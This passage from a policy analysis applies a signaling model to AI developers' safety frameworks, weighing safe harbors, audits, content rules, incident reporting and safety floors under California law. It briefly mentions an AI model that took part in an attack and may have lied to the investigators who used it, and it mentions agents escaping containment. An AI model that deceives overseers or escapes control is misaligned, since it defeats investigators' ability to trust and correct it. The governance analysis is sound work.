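Liability is more likely to increase disclosure of accidents and near misses than of safeguards, because incidents are harder to hide. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already cites incidents that the company allegedly never made public. A developer that fears a similar lawsuit has reason to report incidents promptly, even if its lawyers are removing numbers from its framework.

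## What could make frameworks informative again

Lawmakers, regulators and buyers could each give careful developers more reason to be specific, and the signaling model can help judge their options. In the model, when enforcement is error-prone, specific wording costs a careful developer 65 and a careless one 125, while being believed careful is worth 100. With these values, either only careful developers are specific or all developers hedge, and both outcomes can last. To rule out universal hedging, a measure has to bring a careful developer's cost below 40 percent of the reward for being believed careful, so that it gains by being specific even when all others are vague. To stop careless developers from copying the specific wording, their cost must be at least equal to the full reward.

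| Change to error-prone enforcement | Reward | Careful cost | Careless cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 65 | 125 | Types separate or both hedge |
| Safe harbor that helps only careful developers | 100 | 25 | 125 | Types separate |
| Safe harbor that helps both types | 100 | 25 | 25 | Text reveals nothing |
| Verification that catches more careless developers | 100 | 65 | 185 | Types separate or both hedge |
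| Larger reward | 170 | 65 | 125 | About half of careless developers copy careful ones |
| Verification and a larger reward | 170 | 65 | 185 | Types separate |

The safe harbor cuts a careful developer's chance of a breach finding from 0.30 to 0.10, so the cost of being specific falls to 5 + 0.10 × 200 = 25. The careful developer can then earn 75 by being specific, compared with 60 in the vague pool, while a careless developer would still lose 25 by copying it. But if the careless developer's chance also falls to 0.10, either type could earn 75 by being specific, and readers can't tell which type wrote a specific framework.

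Better verification raises a careless developer's chance of a breach finding from 0.60 to 0.90. That adds 60 to its cost of writing a specific framework, but the original cost of 125 was already enough to deter it. Careful developers still face a cost of 65 and still prefer to pool with careless ones by staying vague, so better verification leads neither type to be specific.

Raising the reward to 170 persuades careful developers to leave the pool, but only just, since each earns 105 by leaving and 102 by staying. Without better verification, however, a careless developer would pay 125 to copy them and get the same reward. With better verification, copying would lose the careless developer 15. Policymakers would have little room for error, because the reward has to be above 162.5 for careful developers to leave and no more than 185 to keep careless ones from following.

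### Excusing honest failures

SB 53 excuses honest and reasonable statements that turn out to be false, but it doesn't excuse honest failures to follow a framework. California's legislature could extend the exemption to those failures. In the model, the extension would end hedging if it eliminated more than about 42 percent of breach findings against careful developers. Careless developers would still not copy careful ones as long as it eliminated no more than about 21 percent of the findings against careless developers.

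Almost any developer can claim good faith, so the law should excuse a broken commitment only when the developer has done things that careful developers already do. Suppose a developer promised 30 days of outside testing and allowed only 12. The law might excuse the developer if it had recorded its reasons before the release, taken another precaution in place of the missing tests, and promptly told the Attorney General about the change. A careless developer could produce the paperwork, but it would also need a real precaution, and lying about one would violate the ban on misleading statements. The law should require all three steps, whereas meeting one condition may be enough under the securities safe harbor.

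A safe harbor that sometimes excuses both careful and careless developers could make every framework specific without helping readers tell the two types apart. If it spared both types two-thirds of their breach findings, the costs would be 25 for careful developers and 45 for careless ones. Only careful developers could gain by leaving the vague pool, so they would leave it, and careless developers would then copy them.

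California considered much broader protection in SB 813, its law on independent verifiers. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft gave developers a defense against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified the model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit under an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

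The early drafts would have relied on the certifier to tell careful developers from careless ones, and a careless developer that was certified would have received the same protection as a careful one. The drafts would also have shielded developers from claims by people their models had hurt, which is much broader than excusing a missed promise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a frontier developer's policy blueprint, argued that the blueprint's other requirements would have little force unless developers stayed liable for severe harms, without a general exemption. A narrow exemption for honest departures from a framework is compatible with that view, because an injured person could still sue.

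Regulators could also reduce wrongful findings by telling developers in advance how they will interpret a clause. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have asked whether its framework required safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, or only for one that could also work independently for long periods. An answer would have protected a developer that wanted to comply, but would have done little for one that didn't intend to add the safeguards under either reading.

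A drawback of advance guidance is that once a regulator approves a sentence, every lawyer has a reason to copy it. If the approved sentence were "our safety committee will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable", the guidance would make vague frameworks legally safer. Regulators would do better to publish examples of specific promises and explain which departures from those promises they would excuse.

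Ziosi and colleagues expect California's first decisions about how to implement SB 53, including how detailed frameworks should be, to shape its approach for years. In the model, a vague convention is easier to prevent than to undo, which is another reason to settle the level of detail early.

### Requiring specific content

A legislature could ban vagueness by requiring every framework to state certain facts, such as the minimum number of days of outside testing, the result that would stop a release, and the name of the person who decides. The case for some minimum is strong. As ARI, an American advocacy group, pointed out in a critique of California's SB 53, a developer could comply with the law by writing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't consider them important. ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, before amendments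 brought it closer to SB 53. That version required reasonable safeguards and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

When every developer has to be specific, readers can no longer learn anything about a developer from the fact that its wording is specific, but they can still learn from the details. They could compare a promise of 30 days with a promise of five, as they can compare banks' answers on the standard privacy form. However, a careless developer can choose a lenient figure, like xAI's limit on dishonesty.

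A content rule also exposes careful developers to wrongful findings. In the model, if readers still couldn't tell the types apart, a careful developer would earn 60 − 65 = −5 under such a rule. With the narrow safe harbor, it would earn 35. A legislature that requires specific promises therefore has good reason to also excuse honest failures.

In November 2026, the Governor of California recommended that the state go further and write the baseline standards itself. Developers would have to undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. They would also have to report more incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. According to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised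 to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

These proposals would shift the legal duty from keeping a promise to meeting a standard. Developers could no longer reduce their liability by promising less on matters the standard covers, so they would lose their main incentive to hedge on those matters, though not in the rest of the framework.

### What an auditor can certify

Illinois already requires annual audits, and California nearly did. A draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to check them against their own protocols and send the results to the Attorney General, according to *SB 813* (2026), a July bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature removed that requirement before passing SB 53.

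The two auditing laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 do not make frameworks informative again. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may accept market-rate fees from the developers they assess, but the fees can't depend on the result. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one.

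Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry of AI auditors under AB 1405 must exist by January 1, 2029, and that after that date unregistered auditors may not audit the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. The June version of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, also barred auditors from accepting a job with a company while auditing it and protected auditors' employees who reported wrongdoing. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step toward future audit requirements. For now, they determine who may audit developers but give developers no reason to agree to an audit.

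Gallagher expects Anthropic's compliance framework to pass an audit easily, and raises the more basic objection that auditing a company against a hollow text achieves very little. This is mostly true of audits that only compare conduct with text. If every developer has promised only that a committee will decide, the auditor can confirm that each committee met, and every developer passes.

Such an audit would still have some value. Anthropic says its compliance framework also covers how it protects model weights and responds to incidents, and an auditor could check whether those procedures exist. A developer that had made up its procedures would fail. But the audit wouldn't show whether the procedures were good enough, which is what most readers want to know.

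Compliance audits could even encourage vague wording, because an auditor with full access finds the lapses of careful developers as well as careless ones. Suppose audits raised the chance of a breach finding by half for both types, to 0.45 for careful developers and 0.90 for careless ones. Specific wording would then cost a careful developer 95. It would earn only 5 by distinguishing itself from careless developers, compared with 60 if both types used vague wording.

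The Illinois law partly guards against this. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, auditors report whether a developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material departure, along with the developer's reasons for it. A careful developer can therefore explain a lapse in the report that discloses it, although the Attorney General may still disagree with the explanation.

The other remedy is to let auditors judge the framework itself. The committee describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which licensed organizations would check large developers twice a year and also assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. Anthropic has proposed that independent evaluators see an unredacted version of a developer's risk report, question its staff, and state in a published review whether they disagree with the report's main conclusions. Under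 either plan, a framework with little substance could receive a bad review even if the developer had fully complied with it.

An auditor who judges adequacy needs a standard to apply. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where a nonprofit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the rules, so companies don't write the standards for their own audits. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government to set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised California on its November recommendations.

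### Whether the auditors will be independent

The White House has obtained promises of outside audits sooner than any state. On December 3, 2026, it announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to set up internal safety teams and bring in outside auditors by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also due to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. But the pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

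Readers could learn more about how careful each company is from the terms of its contract with an auditor. Hiring one won't show which companies are careful, because all six made the same pledge. A careful developer might choose a demanding auditor, give it access to unreleased models and agree in advance to publish its findings. A careless one could meet the same deadline by choosing a lenient auditor and keeping the report private.

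Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. For example, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

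METR used one of those models to read records from about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, its main source of computing power and the maker of its main tool. The investigation still produced findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but readers had to trust METR to resist any pressure created by its dependence on OpenAI.

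If developers can choose and pay lenient auditors, a careless developer may pass an audit as easily as a careful one. Pooled funding, random assignment of auditors, or a government team could reduce that risk. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

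### Incident reports and rewards for proven care

Wider incident reporting would give readers information that doesn't depend on how a framework is worded. If a developer promises strict containment and then reports three escapes, readers can judge the promise by the result. But raw counts are misleading, because a careful developer looks harder for incidents and finds more of them. For the same reason, a law that punished developers for what they reported would expose careful developers to more liability.

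California could avoid this by treating prompt reporting as a reason to reduce a penalty and concealment as a separate violation. Reports would also be more useful if they included how the developer discovered the incident and how long that took. A company that finds an escaped agent within minutes probably has better monitoring than one that hears about it from the victim days later.

Customers and insurers can increase the reward for being careful. A hospital might pay more for an AI system if an outside firm confirmed that it had received the promised 30 days of testing, and an insurer might charge less to cover it. The reward should depend on that confirmation and not on having a framework or an audit certificate, which a careless developer could also obtain. In the model, raising the reward works only if careless developers also face a high enough chance of getting caught.

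Buyers might not pay for thorough checks on their own. When one hospital pays for a check, other hospitals benefit for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. A government or a group of large customers could share the cost by requiring one agreed set of evidence. Being specific would then put a developer at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals would have to produce the same evidence to win the same contracts.

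### Signals other than text

Developers can also show that they are careful without writing a promise. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for governments to make their intentions credible. A government can tie its hands by doing something that will hurt it later if it breaks its word, such as making a public pledge that voters will remember. It can also sink costs, which means spending money now that it can't recover, whatever it does later.

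Under a specific safety framework, a developer faces a penalty only if it breaks a promise. Paying for outside tests, giving researchers access to unreleased models and delaying a release mostly involve sunk costs instead. Their advantage is that they don't expose a careful developer to a penalty for an honest failure. For example, a developer that has already allowed 30 days of testing can't breach a promise to allow it.

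A $1 million test costs a careless developer as much as a careful one, so spending the money doesn't show which kind a developer is. The test helps outsiders tell them apart only if the developer commits to publishing the result before knowing it, because a careless developer should expect a worse result. Giving outside researchers access works in a similar way if they may publish whatever they find.

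A delay can also cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose that postponing a release costs any developer 110 in lost sales, but a careful developer uses the time for tests worth 80 to it. The delay then costs it 30, while a careless developer that does nothing useful with the time loses the full 110. At those costs, the careful developer would delay rather than stay in the pool of developers with vague frameworks, and the careless one wouldn't copy it. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause the general release of new advanced models could be a signal of this kind, if readers believe it gave up real sales. They might instead suspect that a developer delayed because its product wasn't ready, so that the delay cost it very little.

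*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why both kinds of signal may weaken over time. The paper is about how the United States could convince rival states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the reasoning also applies to companies. One problem is that the gain from breaking a promise may grow. An aggressive state could imitate a restrained one until it was strong enough to stop pretending. A careless developer might likewise keep its promises while breaking them would gain it little, then break one when a more capable model could bring in billions of dollars. A fixed fine of $1 million becomes a weaker deterrent as models become more valuable.

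The other problem is that the sender may change. Most signaling models assume that its type is fixed, but governments replace officials, and officials change their minds. AI companies also replace executives, take on new investors and come under pressure from rivals. An expensive test in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about how a developer will behave in 2028. Readers need signals that developers have to repeat, such as publishing outside test results for every major model.

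### When some careless developers still copy

A measure can break up the pool of developers publishing vague frameworks without letting readers identify every careless one. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyzes a similar case in job applications. Applicants of high or low ability can submit written work, which AI helps them produce, and hard evidence, such as a supervised work trial, where AI helps less. The employer can process only a limited amount of hard evidence from each applicant.

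If high-ability and low-ability applicants submit identical applications, they must already be supplying as much hard evidence as the employer allows. Otherwise, a high-ability applicant could stand out by supplying slightly more, which a low-ability applicant would not find worth matching. Allowing more hard evidence can therefore end full pooling. But Vaccari shows that partial pooling may remain, in which some low-ability applicants still copy the high-ability ones while the rest reveal themselves by submitting only basic work.

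A framework resembles the written application, and an outside test resembles the work trial. The safety model produces the same pattern when the reward rises to 170 and verification does not improve. All careful developers write specific frameworks, and about 54 percent of careless ones copy them. Readers then put the chance that a developer with a specific framework is careful at about 74 percent, up from 60 percent when all developers wrote vague ones. A careless developer that copies can therefore expect a reward of 125, equal to its cost of copying, so it has no reason to prefer specific text to vague text.

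Specific frameworks still help readers when some careless developers write them too (partial pooling). A hospital that gains 10 from a careful developer and loses 20 from a careless one would gain about 2 on average by buying from a developer with a specific framework, so it would start buying. But it would still choose a careless developer about a quarter of the time. Regulators might inspect developers with specific frameworks too little if they took the end of general hedging as proof that those developers were careful.

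More verification can leave readers with less information. In Vaccari's model, when the limit on hard evidence rises, companies that sell AI assistance change their products and prices, and may switch from serving high-ability applicants to helping low-ability ones imitate them. AI developers might similarly respond to outside tests by hiring consultants who specialize in passing them. Regulators could make this harder by changing the tests without notice.

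### Whether to identify careful developers or set a floor

Making frameworks informative is worthwhile only if readers gain more than it costs. With the narrow safe harbor, careful developers pay 25 each, an average of 15 across all developers. The hospital gains 6 from knowing who is careful, so three such buyers would cover the cost. If verification is combined with a larger reward, careful developers pay 65 each, and it would take seven buyers to cover that, before counting the auditors' fees. The safe harbor gives readers the same information for much less, if courts can keep careless developers from using it.

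Vaccari also finds that full separation can be worse for society than pooling. When imitation becomes easier, high-ability applicants have to produce more to stand out, and the burden of that extra work can outweigh the benefit of the employer's better decisions. Careful developers could similarly commission more and more tests to impress readers after the tests had stopped improving safety.

A common floor instead makes careless developers behave better, whether or not anyone can identify them. Suppose the state required enough testing and security to turn the hospital's loss of 20 from a careless developer into a gain of 4. The hospital could then buy from any developer and gain 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 on average, more than the 6 it gained when it could tell from frameworks exactly who was careful. As long as buying from a careless developer does no harm, the hospital does at least as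 well without that information.

The floor's advantage over separation is much larger for people who never read frameworks. If a careless developer's model helps someone attack a power grid, the people who lose electricity didn't choose the developer and couldn't have protected themselves by reading its framework more carefully. Separation would protect them only if it led customers, investors or regulators to change what the developer did.

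However, a floor would probably make frameworks less informative. When the worst developer is reasonably safe, readers have less reason to pay extra for the best one. If the reward for being believed careful fell from 100 to 50, a careful developer would earn 30 in the vague pool but only 50 − 25 = 25 by being specific, even with the safe harbor, so it would go back to hedging about anything the floor didn't cover.

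In 1990, the economists Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Hermalin showed that losing a signal can be worthwhile. People sometimes offer unusually generous contract terms just to prove that they are a good risk, and a law that limits such terms can increase efficiency by sparing them the expense. A safety floor requires developers to do more rather than limiting what they may offer, but it can also reduce wasteful signaling because readers no longer need so much proof.

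The strongest objection to a floor is that the state may set it badly. In the Assembly committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the seven-member commission in an earlier draft of SB 813 lacked the expertise to set standards for so many uses of AI. Even good standards could become outdated within a year. Developers might then work to pass obsolete tests, and careful developers might lose the freedom to try something better.

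This objection is weaker for precautions that experts already understand, such as keeping dangerous tests off the open internet, protecting model weights, and giving an outside evaluator a minimum amount of time. A floor makes most sense for these. The objection is much stronger for new dangers, such as AI systems that design their successors, because nobody yet knows what an adequate test would be. Where no standard yet exists, readers will still need evidence of which developers are careful.
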